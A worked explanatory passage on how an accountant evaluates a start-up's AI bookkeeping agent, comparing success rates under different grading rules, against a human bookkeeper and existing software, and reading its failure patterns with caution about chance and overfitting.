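The founders graded the work by eye and thought 66 months were correct, but the blind markers accepted only 60. The agent had help in eight of those 60.

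| What counts as a success | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' own grading, finished months only | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Blind grading, finished months only | 60 of 74 | 81% |
| Blind grading, all months | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Blind grading, all months, no human help | 52 of 80 | 65% |

All four figures describe the same 80 attempts. The founders could have advertised the first figure without inventing anything. The accountant needs the last figure, but because she tested only 80 months, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54 to 75 per cent.

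She can't tell whether 65 per cent is good until she has something to compare it with. She gives the same months to one of her bookkeepers, who gets 70 right and takes 50 minutes over each. The firm's existing matching software, which contains no AI, gets 44 right. Checking a finished month takes 15 minutes, and redoing a failed one takes a bookkeeper 50. If the checks catch every mistake, the average time per month with the agent is

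15 + 0.35 × 50 = 32.5 minutes

The agent therefore saves a good deal of time over doing all the work by hand, even if its true success rate is only 54 per cent. The start-up's first agent, which was right 15 per cent of the time, would have slowed the work to 57.5 minutes.

The existing software takes an average of 37.5 minutes on the same calculation, only five minutes more than the agent. Over 720 months, the agent would save another 60 hours a year, which she can weigh against its price. Even that saving is uncertain, because the agent succeeded on 17 months where the software failed but failed on nine where the software succeeded. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the agent would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

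She then sends the founders and her partners a list of all 28 failures: six unfinished months, 14 wrong answers and eight cases of human help. The list is more useful than the score. Fifteen of the 80 months included payments in foreign currencies, and 12 of the 14 wrong answers came from these. The agent handled the other three without help, so its success rate was 20 per cent on the foreign-currency months and 75 per cent on the rest. She could give the foreign payments to a bookkeeper and the remaining work to the agent.

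But she noticed this pattern only after looking at the results, and with enough categories to choose from, she would probably have found one by chance. The founders have also now seen these 80 months and may adjust the next version to fit them. Before she signs a contract, she should draw a fresh sample from the 620 months she hasn't used for practice or testing.
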